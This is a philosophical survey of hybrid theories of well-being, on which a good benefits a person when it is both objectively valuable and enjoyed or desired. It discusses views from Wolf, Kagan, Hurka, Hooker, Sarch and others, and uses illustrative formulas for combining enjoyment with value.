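Susan Wolf combines the same two elements to answer a different question, what makes a life meaningful. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), Wolf writes that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person can do something about it or with it. Someone who loves a worthwhile cause but can do nothing for it fails the last condition. Wolf separates meaning from happiness and morality, and in *Topics for Public Lectures* she calls it a third dimension of the good life.

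Wolf is asking about meaning rather than well-being, so she can avoid some of the least attractive verdicts of a joint-necessity theory. If the icicle man is thrilled by every icicle that falls, a strict joint-necessity theorist has to say that his winters do nothing for his well-being, whereas Wolf can say that they make him happy without making his life more meaningful. Hurka reads her as holding that attraction and worth each have some value separately, and that meaning adds more when they come together. So one can accept everything Wolf believes about meaning and still reject the joint-necessity theory of well-being. Her examples are also weaker evidence for that theory than they first appear. Many people feel that something is missing from the life of a bored doctor who saves hundreds of patients, but that may be meaning rather than well-being.

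### Connecting the attitude with the good

The theory requires pleasure to be directed at the good, so it is not enough for the two to be present together. Hurka uses the case of someone who eats delicious chocolate while reading poetry and gets nothing out of the poetry. She enjoys the chocolate, but the theory requires her to enjoy the poetry. For the same reason, a back massage does not make Cici enjoy her bee-keeping.

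A person can also take pleasure in a good they do not have, as when a man delights in his friendship with a colleague who privately despises him. Hurka therefore adds that the good must really exist in the person's life. With this addition, enjoyment theories fit most people's view of Nozick's experience machine, since the user takes pleasure in a great novel that nobody has written. Hooker disagrees, arguing that joy based on a false belief can still contribute something to well-being.

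Kagan also suggests, plausibly in Hurka's view, that the good should cause the pleasure. Suppose a mathematician has found a correct proof and takes great pleasure in having found it, but only because a hypnotist told her to, and she would feel the same if the proof were wrong. The causal condition excludes her case because her pleasure, though directed at a real good, is not caused by it. But suppose the hypnotist chose her because he had heard about the proof. The proof then helped cause her pleasure, but by a route that seems irrelevant, so Kagan has to say which causal routes count.

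Lovett and Riedener's theory, on which people benefit from contact with good things, faces a similar difficulty, and their solution may help here. They imagine an ancient Roman who causes a chariot accident. Two people giving first aid fall in love, and Leonardo is one of their distant descendants. The Roman helped cause the *Last Supper*, but its beauty does not benefit him. Lovett and Riedener conclude that contact requires what they call manifestation. If an arsonist lights petrol, the fire manifests the petrol's flammability. If the arsonist then goes to prison, the flammability helped cause the imprisonment, but the imprisonment does not manifest it. Similarly, a beautiful painting is disposed to please sensitive viewers, and their pleasure manifests its beauty. By contrast, the mathematician's pleasure manifests her suggestibility, however the hypnotist came to choose her. Kagan could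 therefore require that the pleasure manifest the good, though he would then also have to accept an account of dispositions.

It is less clear whether a person must enjoy the good because it is good. A man might enjoy knowing a lot about Vermeer only because it impresses his dinner guests. He takes pleasure in his knowledge, and the knowledge causes the pleasure, but he would be just as pleased to know about wine. A moderate condition would exclude his case by requiring people to enjoy a good for the features that make it good, such as the understanding that knowledge brings. A stricter condition would require them to experience it as good.

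Lovett and Riedener interpret both Kagan and Darwall as accepting something like the stricter condition. Hurka describes an account on which virtue consists in fitting attitudes, such as desiring knowledge for its own sake. If enjoying good things as good is another such attitude, the stricter condition implies that nobody can be well off without being at least a little virtuous. Kagan argues that well-being requires some virtue.

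The stricter condition seems to exclude the man who enjoys his friends without thinking friendship worth much. It might not exclude him if people can recognise value through their feelings, without making a judgement. Rossi and Tappolet argue in *Well-Being as Fitting Happiness* that they can. Fear of a dog presents the dog as fearsome, and joy presents its object as worth being joyful about, whatever the person believes. On their theory, well-being consists in happiness made up of feelings whose objects really have the value they are presented as having.

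Hooker doubts that all feelings work like this. He thinks it is a stretch to say that the pleasant taste of coffee represents the coffee as having an evaluative property, and he suspects that euphoria sometimes has no object. These doubts have little force in the case of joy in a friend's company, which clearly has an object. But the moderate condition already deals with the man who knows about Vermeer, and it does not depend on any theory of the emotions, so a hybrid theorist has little reason to adopt the stricter one.

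Another question is whether a person must enjoy a good at the time it occurs. Adams imagines a woman who has swum the English Channel and was cold, tired and anxious for most of the swim. He thinks we may still count the swim as something she enjoys in her life if she savours the achievement. Woodard agrees that it is hard to believe the enjoyment and the good must be simultaneous, but he notes that we might be uncomfortable if years or decades separated them.

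Part of this discomfort goes away if the good she enjoys is the achievement rather than the swimming. The swimming was over before the pleasure began, but she still has the achievement when she savours it at eighty, because it is still true that she swam the Channel. This answer works less well for goods that do not last. A man who was bored by a concert at twenty may look back on it fondly at sixty, but he is no longer hearing the music, and it is doubtful that he has ever enjoyed its beauty.

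Whether and when the crossing benefits the swimmer also depends on which attitude a theory requires. Suppose she reaches the French coast but dies of exhaustion before she can feel pleased. On an enjoyment theory, the crossing added nothing to her well-being. On Raz's theory, it benefited her as soon as she succeeded. On the version of Parfit's suggestion that requires wanting, it benefited her while she swam, if she strongly wanted to be swimming and not merely to have swum.

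### What counts as good

Woodard observes that most of these philosophers have spent more time on condition (a) than on condition (b). Parfit names his four goods as examples and does not argue for them. A few pages earlier, his sample objective list includes moral goodness, the development of one's abilities and being a good parent, but not mutual love, and he does not explain the difference. Kagan names no particular goods in his formula. Raz gives examples of goals, but a goal is not worthwhile just because it is a project or a relationship. According to Hurka, Wolf finds worth in moral and intellectual accomplishments, among other things.

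Kraut argues that a theory of the good must let us judge which desires are worth satisfying. He thinks that ancient and medieval philosophers did better in this respect, although their conceptions of the good were too narrow. His argument is a reason to have some standard of objective value, but it does not establish what meets that standard.

Adams offers more than the others, defining excellence as the goodness of whatever is worthy of love or admiration. The chapter *Well-being and excellence* gives the examples of a sunset, a mathematical proof, a great novel, an unselfish deed and an athletic performance. Adams explains excellence as resemblance to God, but he keeps this explanation separate from the meaning of the word, so an atheist could accept his definition and explain excellence in another way. Neither the definition nor the explanation helps much in deciding whether a given thing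 is excellent. For that, Adams relies on the evaluative beliefs that people learn from others and then revise for themselves, and he thinks a good theory should not overturn too many of the beliefs they hold most confidently.

One can reasonably study a theory's structure before settling its list of goods, since the formula is compatible with any list. But the theory has no implications for particular people until someone supplies a list. If skilful play is on the list, Bruckner's icicle man, who enjoys the challenge as a bowler does, benefits from his winters. If only Parfit's four goods count, his winters don't benefit him unless they involve one of those goods, and the same is true of the bowler's evenings.

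## Unenjoyed achievements and pleasure in trivial things

A strict joint-necessity theorist has to say that a man who loves his weekly bowling game gets no benefit from it if bowling is not on the list of objective goods. The theorist also has to say that a man who bowls superbly but takes no interest in it gets no benefit, even if bowling is on the list. Woodard treats these as two halves of one objection. To many people, engagement and objective value each seem enough for at least a small benefit. A life with many pleasures taken in worthless things and nothing else of value seems somewhat better than the same life without those pleasures. Similarly, if two lives differ only in how much unenjoyed achievement they contain, many people will prefer the one with more.

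### A drink before bed

Hooker (2015), in *The Elements of Well-Being*, directs the objection at Joseph Raz's theory that well-being consists mainly in success in worthwhile goals. Hooker imagines Ajay, who has had some success, great or small, in pursuing such goals. Ajay then discovers a drink to savour every night before bed, or starts having especially pleasant dreams. His goals and his success haven't changed, so any improvement must come from the pleasure. Hooker thinks Ajay is better off, though only slightly.

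Raz grants that lying in the sun or noticing a pretty rose is a real pleasure, and valuable as a pleasure, but denies that it makes a person's life go better. He makes an exception for a flower lover, who makes room in his life for flowers, so that seeing a rose adds slightly to the success of something he cares about. Hooker agrees that roses matter more to the flower lover, but sees no reason to conclude that they do nothing for anyone else. Hooker is willing to rank passive pleasures very low, perhaps so low that no amount of them would be worth choosing over a significant amount of other goods.

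Hooker has the stronger argument here, since Raz explains only why one man gains more from the rose than another. But the drink is a slightly awkward example, because someone who savours the same drink every night has begun to set aside time for it, and Raz could count it among his pursuits. The dreams are a better example, since few people organise their lives around what they will dream.

### Achievement without pleasure

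Sarch (2009), in *On the Objectivity of Welfare*, describes a man who, by a genetic fluke, can't feel pleasure, pain, satisfaction or dissatisfaction. He still has highly worthwhile goals, and because he feels no fear and nothing distracts him, he is exceptionally successful. Sarch admits that this life is cold and robotic, but thinks it is much better for the man than a life spent watching paint dry. Neither life contains any pleasure or pain, so pleasure can't explain the difference.

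Sarch also argues that if a life without pleasure or pain were worth nothing to the person living it, people should be indifferent between that life and no life at all, leaving aside reasons such as wanting to help their children. He suspects that most people would prefer to live. This argument is weaker, because the same people would probably prefer watching paint dry to being dead. Their preference may show that they value being conscious, but it is not evidence that they value achievement.

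Fred Feldman, whose hedonism Sarch is criticising, accepts the opposite verdict, that "a life without attitudinal pleasure or pain is a life without value". (Attitudinal pleasure is pleasure taken in something, rather than a pleasant sensation.) Nobody has met such a man, so it is hard to know how much to trust our reactions to his case. Among joint-necessity theories, only those that require enjoyment imply that he gains nothing. He benefits on Raz's theory because he wants to reach his goals and works for them.

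Hurka finds Sarch's case persuasive but offers a more realistic one. Suppose Picasso paints, and Tiger Woods plays golf, only to make money. Either man would switch to something as trivial as counting blades of grass if it paid better, and if someone gave him the money, he would stop work and eat chocolate. Neither enjoys or wants his work for its own sake, so both fail the attitude condition whether it requires enjoyment or desire. But their lives are full of pleasure, love and satisfied desires. Woods even enjoys himself on the course, because he is pleased to be earning so much and loves walking down a green fairway in the sunshine. He would love the walk just as much if he were there to count the grass.

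We then compare Woods with a version of himself who does count the grass and has the same motive, income and pleasures. A strict joint-necessity theorist has to say that the golfer is no better off. Hurka thinks the golfer's life is significantly better.

The Woods case is harder to dismiss than Sarch's because it rules out a rival explanation of why people see no value in unenjoyed achievement. Hurka suggests that they may be imagining an entirely joyless life. If a good matters more the less of it someone already has, a total lack of pleasure could be so serious that an achievement hardly seems to count beside it. Woods has plenty of pleasure, so a joyless life can't be why someone denies that his golf benefits him. His psychology is also familiar, since many people do excellent work for the money.

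In another case from Sarch, Jack and Jill get the same pleasure from looking at the same works of art. Jill made the works but takes no pleasure in having made them. Sarch thinks Jill's life is somewhat better for her. But he also shows that a hedonist could agree, by giving more weight to pleasures that are more appropriate for a particular person to feel, such as Jill's pleasure in art she created. A hedonist can't easily give the same explanation for Woods, because his pleasure in the sunshine has nothing to do with his golf.

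Hurka's comparison doesn't control for what the work does for other people. Picasso's paintings have delighted millions, while a count of grass delights nobody else. We could remove this difference by supposing that a fire destroys every canvas before anyone else sees it. Picasso has still painted superbly, but some people will now be less sure that he is better off for it.

Hooker goes further and argues that a good can benefit someone who resents it. A woman might resent a relationship for years and then realise that it was a blessing. She may think that she was better off all along than she knew. If she is right, the relationship would have benefited her even if she had died still resenting it. A joint-necessity theorist can deny that she was better off all along. On an enjoyment theory, perhaps the relationship began to benefit her when she came to appreciate it, as the Channel crossing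 benefits a swimmer who savours it later.

### Denying the intuitions

Joint-necessity theorists can deny that unenjoyed achievements benefit anyone. Woodard points out that this leaves them no worse off than hedonists, and philosophers don't usually treat such achievements as a decisive objection to hedonism. Hedonism may seem more stable, because hedonists think achievements never add to well-being in themselves, whereas joint-necessity theorists think they do when they are enjoyed. Woodard replies that the joint-necessity view looks unstable only if we forget that it makes both the achievement and the enjoyment necessary for the benefit.

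But the comparison with hedonism covers only half of the objection. A hedonist who denies that Woods gains from his golf accepts that Ajay gains from his dreams, while a strict joint-necessity theorist has to deny both. The hedonist's reasons are also of limited use to the joint-necessity theorist. Bramble's experience requirement excludes only achievements that make no difference to what a person's experiences are like, and playing golf does affect Woods's experiences. To exclude the golf, a hedonist must add that only the pleasant and unpleasant aspects of experience count, which doesn't explain why a pleasant dream would be worthless.

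Kagan is more conciliatory. He suggests that when someone has objective goods but takes no pleasure in them, their life "might be going fairly well" although they are "not particularly well off". He can therefore agree that the golf makes Woods's life better and still deny that it adds to Woods's well-being.

This distinction has some independent support, because a life includes events outside a person's body and mind, such as what becomes of a painting, and these might improve the life without changing the person. But Kagan also thinks that unenjoyed knowledge can improve a life without making the person better off, even though understanding a proof, for example, changes the person's mind. To explain why the person is no better off, he has to appeal to the enjoyment condition, which the distinction was meant to defend.

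Critics can also insist that their intuition was about well-being from the start. Heathwood, in *Happiness and Well-Being*, describes the central question about well-being as what directly makes people better or worse off, and Hurka's supporters will say they were asking that question about Woods. A test that Hooker uses in another dispute may help. He doubts that we regard living morally as a distinct element of well-being, because we don't feel sorry for people who fail to do it. If Woods had spent his career counting grass, some people would feel sorry for him, but others would think only that a great talent had gone to waste, which is not obviously a loss to a man with money, love and sunshine. Kagan's reply is therefore a reasonable defence for people who react in the second way.

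It doesn't help with Ajay, whose dreams, if they improve anything, seem to improve his own life. Kagan himself is less strict about enjoyment of worthless things. Hurka notes that Kagan sometimes suggests such enjoyment has a little value.

### Bodily pleasure as enjoyment of a good

Another way to deal with Ajay's drink is to find something good that he is enjoying. Adams believes that enjoying physical pleasure is normally a way of enjoying healthy life, which he considers an excellence, so relatively few enjoyments may lack a worthwhile object. Kagan goes further and suggests that sensory pleasure might always be enjoyment of the goodness of one's own body.

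If either suggestion is right, joint-necessity theorists can accept many of the pleasures their critics accuse them of dismissing. But both fit badly with the requirement that pleasure be directed at the good. Ajay's pleasure is in the taste of his drink, and he may not be thinking about his body. Kagan could answer that savouring a taste just is enjoying one's body at work. But a life of chocolate and mud baths would then be full of enjoyed goods, and to avoid ranking that life highly, he would need to say that those goods were very minor.

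Some pleasures remain in any case, such as Woodard's example of the non-sensory pleasure that someone might take in counting grains of sand. A dream of flying is similar, since the dreamer enjoys something he only seems to be doing.

### Goods that people supposedly fail to want

William Lauinger defends the attitude condition in *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being*. On his theory, a basic good such as friendship, health, knowledge, accomplishment or pleasure is part of a person's well-being if and only if, and because, the person desires it. Objectivists complain that friendship would surely benefit someone who happened not to want it. Lauinger answers in two steps:

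- **Almost everyone wants the basic goods.** People need not feel a desire to have it. If a man takes the subway to see paintings and flies to see mountains, the best explanation is a general desire for beauty, and Lauinger thinks such desires are built into human beings. An extreme introvert may want friendship but fear being hurt. A severely depressed student may want accomplishment but feel terrible and expect to fail.
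- **The rare exceptions can't take part in the good.** Lauinger accepts that some people with severe autism have no appreciable desire for friendship. He argues that they are also incapable of engaging in it, and that a good cannot benefit someone who is unable to engage in it.

Lauinger also rules out examples unless there is good evidence that they could occur in a world relevantly like ours. That might exclude Sarch's achiever, but Lauinger does not need to exclude him, because the man presumably wants accomplishment and so benefits from it. Ajay benefits too, since pleasure is one of the basic goods and he presumably wants it. Lauinger can say that Woods, like everyone, wants accomplishment, even though he thinks only about the money. The theory requires only that a person want the good in general, so Woods's golf benefits him, as Hurka believes.

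This answer is effective if the psychology is right. But suppose that Woods has no desire for accomplishment. The second step doesn't apply to him, because he is clearly able to accomplish things. Lauinger would have to say that no such person exists, which is a strong claim to base on what people in general pursue. Lauinger's account of severe autism is also questionable, because it relies on how children behave towards others, even though he warns against inferring from the introvert's behaviour that she doesn't want friends. He also quotes Donna Williams, an autistic writer who often turned down invitations but told her doctor that she wanted real friendships.

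The answer creates another problem. If everyone has an unfelt desire for knowledge, so does the chemistry student, and what she learned benefits her even though she feels no enthusiasm for it. Lauinger acknowledges that his theory is about as close to objectivism as a theory can be without being a version of it. He can satisfy most objectivists, but some people adopted the attitude condition to exclude the chemistry student's case, and in his theory it no longer does.

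### If each condition merely helps

None of these replies explains why a pleasant dream is worth nothing, and Lauinger avoids the problem only by counting pleasure itself as a good. A theorist may therefore prefer the looser kind of holism, on which enjoyment and value each contribute something alone and more together. Hurka calls such theories moderate, and the amounts can be calculated in many ways. Hooker similarly holds that the wholehearted and successful pursuit of worthwhile goals is ideal, but that its elements still bring some benefit separately.

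A theorist who makes this change gives up the resonance constraint. The chemistry student now gains a little, and so does the icicle man if desire is the relevant attitude. This will not satisfy people who thought that neither of them gained anything.

Hurka doubts that even a moderate theory can easily accommodate Ajay's case. He argues that pleasure in knowledge adds to the value of knowing because it is a fitting response to something worthwhile. Pleasure in a drink is not fitting in this way, so it is a different ingredient of well-being. A theorist who says that the drink benefits Ajay therefore has to list pleasure as a separate good, as many pluralists already do.

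The change also weakens the case that the combination has any special value. Parfit's suggestion assumed that knowledge and the enjoyment of it are worth little or nothing apart, but Hurka thinks each is worth a good deal alone. He thinks even Aristotle's pleasure in his mistaken physics was good, because delight in what one takes to be knowledge is a virtuous attitude. Someone who knows chemistry without enjoying it is still worse off than someone who enjoys it, but the missing pleasure and the missing attitude might account for the whole difference. Hurka allows that the combination may add something more, but asks how anyone could tell whether it does.

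## How attitude and value add up

If a pleasant dream and an unenjoyed achievement each do a person a little good, a theory of well-being needs a rule for combining enjoyment with value. Joint-necessity theorists need one too, because their formula specifies which things benefit a person but not how much. Few philosophers have offered such a rule. In *Multi‐Component Theories of Well‐being and Their Structure* (2012), Sarch complains that even people who propose theories with several components have not dealt adequately with the mathematics.

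Woodard sketches a toy theory in which E stands for how much someone enjoys a thing and G for how good the thing is. Suppose a woman has an achievement that leaves her cold (E 0, G 6), a delicious but worthless bedtime drink (E 6, G 0), and an evening class that she quite enjoys in a fairly worthwhile subject (E 3, G 3). The numbers are invented, and a score means something only in comparison with other scores under the same rule. Here are three simple rules and the scores they give to the achievement, the drink and the class, in that order:

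- **E + G** gives 6, 6 and 6. One more unit of enjoyment adds 1 to her well-being whatever she is enjoying. This is pluralism, and neither enjoyment nor value is necessary for a benefit.
- **E × G** gives 0, 0 and 9. This is joint necessity, since the product is zero whenever E or G is zero. One more unit of enjoyment adds G, which is nothing in the case of the drink.
- **E + G + 0.5EG** gives 6, 6 and 10.5. Neither enjoyment nor value is necessary, but one more unit of enjoyment adds 1 + 0.5G, which is 1 for the drink and 2.5 for the class.

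Unlike the plain sum, the product and the sum with a bonus are holist in Woodard's sense, because they count enjoyment for more when its object is better. The bonus represents what G. E. Moore called an organic unity, a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values its parts would have alone.

A theorist need not treat the two sides alike. Hurka suggests that we can read John Stuart Mill's theory of higher pleasures this way. On this reading, every pleasure has some value, reading poetry without pleasure has none, and enjoying poetry has the most. The rule E + 0.5EG expresses this, and gives the woman's achievement a value of 0, her drink 6 and her class 7.5.

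### A concert for a friend

The choice of rule matters for an objection to hybrid theories that Woodard quotes from Heathwood (2010). Suppose we want to thank a friend for a favour. She would be ecstatic at a Madonna concert and would only mildly enjoy a Miles Davis concert, but the theory counts Davis's music as much worthier of enjoyment. Heathwood argues that, if we fill in the details suitably, the theory will imply that we benefit her most by sending her to hear Davis. He objects that this "is not how we conceive of rewarding people".

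Suppose the Madonna concert has an E of 9 and a G of 2, and the Davis concert an E of 3 and a G of 8.

| Rule | Achievement (0, 6) | Drink (6, 0) | Class (3, 3) | Madonna (9, 2) | Davis (3, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E + G | 6 | 6 | 6 | 11 | 11 |
| E × G | 0 | 0 | 9 | 18 | 24 |
| E + G + 0.5EG | 6 | 6 | 10.5 | 20 | 23 |
| E + 0.5EG | 0 | 6 | 7.5 | 18 | 15 |
| 2E + G | 6 | 12 | 9 | 20 | 14 |

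Davis scores higher on the product, 24 to 18, as Heathwood predicts, but the two tie at 11 on the sum, and Madonna scores higher on 2E + G, 20 to 14. Woodard replies to Heathwood that hybrid theories differ on this point, and that those giving priority to enjoyment imply that the friend should hear Madonna. The rule 2E + G does not quite prove this, because it is a weighted sum and so is not a hybrid by Woodard's definition. But the rule based on Mill is holist, and Madonna scores higher on it, 18 to 15. Even a joint-necessity theorist can get this result by squaring the enjoyment before multiplying, which gives Madonna 162 and Davis 72.

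A weaker form of Heathwood's objection still applies. If the friend's enjoyment of Madonna were 5 instead of 9, the rule based on Mill would favour Davis by 15 to 10, although she would still enjoy Madonna more. Any rule that gives objective value much weight will sometimes favour what a person enjoys less. Hybrid theorists can reply that this result is easier to accept when the difference in enjoyment is small, and that a reward should please the person who gets it, so it may not be the thing that does them most good.

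### Units, zeros and negative numbers

Adding enjoyment and value requires a common unit. If we double every enjoyment score, the concerts no longer tie and Madonna's comes out ahead, yet 2E + G is the same sum with enjoyment measured in units half the size. Someone who adds therefore has to say how much enjoyment is worth a given amount of value. Sarch, whose own theory combines happiness with success in worthwhile projects, suggests choosing units so that a rational person would be indifferent between one more unit of happiness and one more unit of success. He admits that finding the right exchange rate would take a long time and would depend on our intuitions about many particular trade-offs.

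The product avoids this problem, since doubling every E doubles every score and Davis stays ahead. But it requires a true zero on each scale. Suppose two critics agree that the Davis concert is 6 points better than the Madonna concert, but one scores them 8 and 2 and the other scores them 10 and 4. The sum is a tie for both critics. With the product, Davis wins on the first critic's scores, but Madonna wins by 36 to 30 on the second's. So a theorist who multiplies has to know exactly where zero value lies. Counting grass may be a fair guess for zero, but it is hard to say how far above it a pop song is.

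Both scales also go below zero, because people dislike some things and some things are bad. Suppose a man's friends betray him (G −4) and he is miserable about it (E −3). Multiplying the two negatives gives 12, which would mean the betrayal does him more good than the evening class did the woman. The sum with a bonus gives a more sensible −1. But if the betrayal is twice as bad and he is twice as miserable, that rule gives him a benefit of 10.

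The product rule also causes trouble when E and G have opposite signs. If a girl hates playing the violin, E is negative, so she is worse off the better she plays. If a man enjoys something bad, G is negative, so he is worse off the more he enjoys it. Some philosophers might welcome the second result, but they would need a reason to accept it other than the multiplication.

### Ill-being and pleasure in bad things

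Ill-being is what makes a life go badly for the person living it. A theory of well-being does not determine a theory of ill-being, and Woodard notes that two hybrid theorists could agree about well-being but disagree about ill-being. Part of the reason is that enjoying something good has three possible opposites: disliking something bad, disliking something good, and enjoying something bad.

A joint-necessity theorist might choose the first, and say that a thing harms someone if and only if, and because, it is objectively bad and they dislike it. This correctly implies that the betrayed man is worse off. But suppose a woman can't sleep because she hates the sound of her neighbour's wind chimes. Nothing is objectively bad about the sound, so on this theory it does not harm her in itself. The theorist could plausibly reply that her suffering is objectively bad and that she dislikes it. But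 then it is hard to deny that pleasure is objectively good, in which case Ajay's pleasant dreams benefit him after all. The theory also implies that a betrayal does no harm in itself to a man who knows about it and doesn't mind.

People disagree more about whether enjoying something bad benefits a person. Hooker describes Randolph, a vindictive man who takes joy in the belief that his old rival is miserable. Some people will say that this sadistic pleasure makes Randolph better off, and others will deny it. Hooker says he can't resolve the dispute. Sarch acknowledges Heathwood's point that a theory could give pleasures in base objects a negative score, but he can't accept that any pleasure fails to do the person at least a little good.

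Sarch's view seems better, because the nastiness of Randolph's joy explains most of our hostility to it without the further claim that it harms him. A hybrid theorist who agrees can discount pleasure in bad things instead of reversing its sign, for example by dividing E by 1 plus the badness of the object. A joy of 6 in something with a value of −2 would then be worth 2 to Randolph. This gives up the single formula, but multiplying the two values worked well only when both were positive.

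### Whole lives

Sarch moves from scoring one thing at a time to scoring a whole life, starting with its total happiness and its total success in worthwhile projects. He thinks that adding these totals gives the wrong results. Suppose Jerry takes enormous pleasure in trashy magazines and accomplishes nothing, so that he has 100 units of happiness and no success, while Kerry has 25 units of each. The sum is 100 for Jerry and 50 for Kerry. Sarch doubts that Jerry is better off, and he does not think that more and more pleasure of this sort could make up for accomplishing nothing. A bonus for combining happiness and success would put Kerry ahead, but Jerry could still overtake her by enjoying his magazines even more. Multiplying the totals would give Jerry zero however much he enjoyed them, but Sarch objects that it would also give zero to a successful life without pleasure.

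Sarch then tries a version with thresholds, on which a life cannot be even minimally good without a certain amount of happiness and a certain amount of success. No surplus of one makes up for a shortage of the other. Suppose each threshold is 10 and a minimally good life scores 20. A woman with 100 units of happiness and 9 of success scores less than 20, however happy she becomes. One more unit of success takes her to about 110, a jump that Sarch concedes is strange.

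The theory he prefers has no such jump. He calls it the Discount/Inflation Theory, and it works like this:

- Happiness and success each make a contribution to well-being, and the two contributions are added together.
- If a person's success is below a threshold, each further unit of happiness contributes less than the one before, though always something. If it is above the threshold, each further unit contributes more.
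- If the person is unhappy on balance, success above the threshold softens the harm of further unhappiness, and success below it makes that harm worse.
- The contribution of success depends on happiness in the same way.

This rule gives sensible results for Jerry and Kerry, and it handles negative happiness much better than multiplication does. But it works with totals, so it doesn't distinguish between enjoying the good things in one's life and enjoying something else. Sarch discusses this problem in connection with thresholds, comparing two people who have equal success and equal pleasure. One gets her pleasure from her success, while the other succeeds joylessly and gets all his pleasure from trashy magazines. Sarch accepts his theory's implication that they are equally well off, and thinks that any difference between them is small.

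Suppose a man and a woman each have 6 units of pleasure and 6 of success, but he enjoys only his magazines, while she enjoys her success. If we multiply the totals, both score 36. Kagan and Adams cannot accept that the two are equally well off, because they require people to enjoy the good things themselves. If we multiply item by item, she still scores 36, but he scores 0, because his magazines bring him no success and his successes bring him no pleasure. Whether we apply a rule to totals or to individual items can therefore matter as much as which rule we choose.

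### Fittingness

Hurka argues that E is an objective part of well-being, as G is, though it looks like the subjective part in all these rules. Hybrid theories require pleasure in the good thing itself, so Hurka thinks the property that matters is fittingness, which an attitude has when its object merits it. The property can't simply be pleasantness, because eating chocolate has that too. Fittingness is objective because it doesn't depend on any further attitude. For example, a woman's delight in a good poem is fitting whether or not she is glad to be delighted.

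Painful attitudes can also be fitting, as when a man notices a malicious desire in himself and is ashamed of it. Hurka asks whether the shame and the desire together have extra value, as the delight and the poem supposedly do. If they do, pleasure plays no part in producing that value, and the theory combines two objective factors. A hybrid theorist can answer that only pleasant attitudes produce the extra value, but must then explain why pleasure in something good forms a special whole when pain at something bad does not. Hurka can find no good explanation.

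The resonance constraint may provide one. Fitting shame may make the man more admirable without making him better off, and the hybrid theorist wants to know what is good for him. Pleasure is one way a good connects with the person who has it. Hurka could reply that the pleasure is then a separate benefit, which we can simply add.

The evening class illustrates Hurka's doubt about whether the combination adds anything. It scored 10.5 on the sum with a bonus. If a fitting attitude is a good in its own right, worth 4.5 in this case, then adding it to the knowledge (3) and the pleasure (3) also gives 10.5, with no organic unity.

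The two accounts differ if the teacher is a crank and everything the woman learned is false. She still has her pleasure and an attitude that would suit real knowledge, so the sum of separate goods gives her 7.5, while the sum with a bonus gives her only 3. Hurka's high opinion of Aristotle's delight in his mistaken physics suggests that he would prefer the larger figure. He compares the case of someone who is pleased by what she believes is a friend's happiness. Her pleasure is good, and so is the happiness if it exists. He doubts that the truth of her belief is a third good, and asks why there should be one when someone is pleased by something in her own life. He admits that others may think the two cases are different.

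Hooker uses a similar example to argue for the value of joy based on a false belief. Amir lived three hundred years ago, on the other side of the world from his sister Nur. Her letters described a happy family and many friends, and he took great joy in her good fortune until he died. In fact she was miserable. Hooker thinks the joy made Amir better off. He calls it unfitting because it misrepresents Nur's life, whereas Hurka would call it fitting because Amir believed he was rejoicing in her happiness. They differ mostly over the word "fitting", and both think Amir's joy had value.

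Hooker also considers an argument that fit itself brings a benefit. Teresa Bruno-Niño imagines that Cocoa finishes a beautiful drawing and feels happily proud of it. Cocoa could instead have been glad that the drawing existed but felt nothing about herself as its maker, or just had a pleasant sensation. Bruno-Niño thinks the pride contains an extra benefit because it fits what Cocoa has done. Hooker finds the example powerful, but says someone could reply that joyful pride is simply a sweeter or richer experience. In that case, the experience itself would account for the extra benefit, and the example would be no evidence of a bonus for fit.

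Fit may matter more in friendship. Hooker suggests that a close relationship may not benefit someone whose friends are too bad to merit the affection, or that it may benefit them less, which is the more lenient view. The lenient view is a holist rule for a single item on an objective list, so it could be true even if enjoyment and value generally just add up.

### Attitudes with power of their own

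Steven Wall and David Sobel agree with Hurka that a fully objective theory can include enjoyment of the good, so they conclude that a real hybrid must give people's attitudes a larger role. They distinguish warranted attitudes, which respond appropriately to something objectively good or bad, from warrantless ones, which have neutral objects. A mathematician's love of a beautiful proof is warranted, while a preference for one brand of whisky over another probably is not. In their view, a theory has a subjective part only if warrantless attitudes can benefit people. They call their own theory a robust hybrid because attitudes and objective value can each benefit people independently.

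Wall and Sobel (2025), in *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being*, defend this way of drawing the distinction, which they call the "Revised Euthyphronic View". The name comes from Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether their love makes it holy. An objectivist about well-being gives the first sort of answer, and a subjectivist the second.

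Their best evidence comes from what they call matters of mere taste. People like certain flavours, colours and sounds, and are better off for getting them, although nothing about a flavour makes it objectively worth liking. Sobel calls the idea that such likings help to ground value the "Modest Claim", because he did not expect it to be very controversial. It is hard to deny that someone who loves one whisky and merely likes another benefits more from the one she loves.

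The next step is more controversial. Parfit accepted in his later work that liking a sensation can give us reasons, even though we have no reason to like it, but he denied that desires can. Wall and Sobel ask what justifies the difference. The best answer they find is that when we like a sensation, we are always accurately informed about it, because it is present, and no objective reason conflicts with our liking it. But some desires also meet both conditions. The grass counter knows exactly what grass is like, and counting it is harmless. They conclude that if he wants to count grass, doing so benefits him at least a little, even if it gives him no pleasure.

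A defender of Parfit could instead distinguish likings from bare desires. Liking a taste changes what the experience is like, but satisfying a desire may not change a person's experience. Anyone who accepts Bramble's experience requirement therefore has a reason to count likings and ignore bare desires. So Wall and Sobel's argument is strongest against people who already think that well-being depends on more than experience.

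On their theory, objective goods can also benefit people who do not care for them. A woman who plays the violin well but doesn't enjoy it may still benefit from the skill and understanding she has developed. This conflicts with the resonance constraint, but Wall and Sobel argue that anyone who takes objective value seriously must resist resonance at some point. Suppose a person deliberates properly and values one thing more than another. The claim that the other can't be better for her seems as plausible as the resonance constraint. But if that claim is true, objective value can only break ties between things she values equally. The product rule violates the claim, since it implies that the friend is better off hearing Davis, even though she likes that concert less. Joint-necessity theorists who multiply attitude and value already accept this result, so it is unclear why they should deny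 that goods she doesn't like at all can benefit her.

They can reply that the friend mildly enjoys Davis and so is not completely alienated from the benefit, whereas the original complaint was about goods for which a person feels nothing. But she might still feel quite alienated if told that a dull evening was better for her than an ecstatic one.

Wall and Sobel think resonance matters in several ways but isn't required for every benefit. Some goods, such as friendship, require the right attitudes. Caring about an activity usually helps a person get more out of it, and loving something good can be a further benefit. Where nothing objective is at stake, as with the whiskies, preferences determine how much each option benefits someone. They also think a life as a whole is good for the person living it only if it is acceptable by both objective and subjective standards, although neither standard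 has to be met for every individual benefit. Great suffering can ruin a life full of achievement and friendship, and a life of pleasure on Nozick's machine isn't good either. Sarch's thresholds are one way to make this precise, if we can accept the jump they involve.

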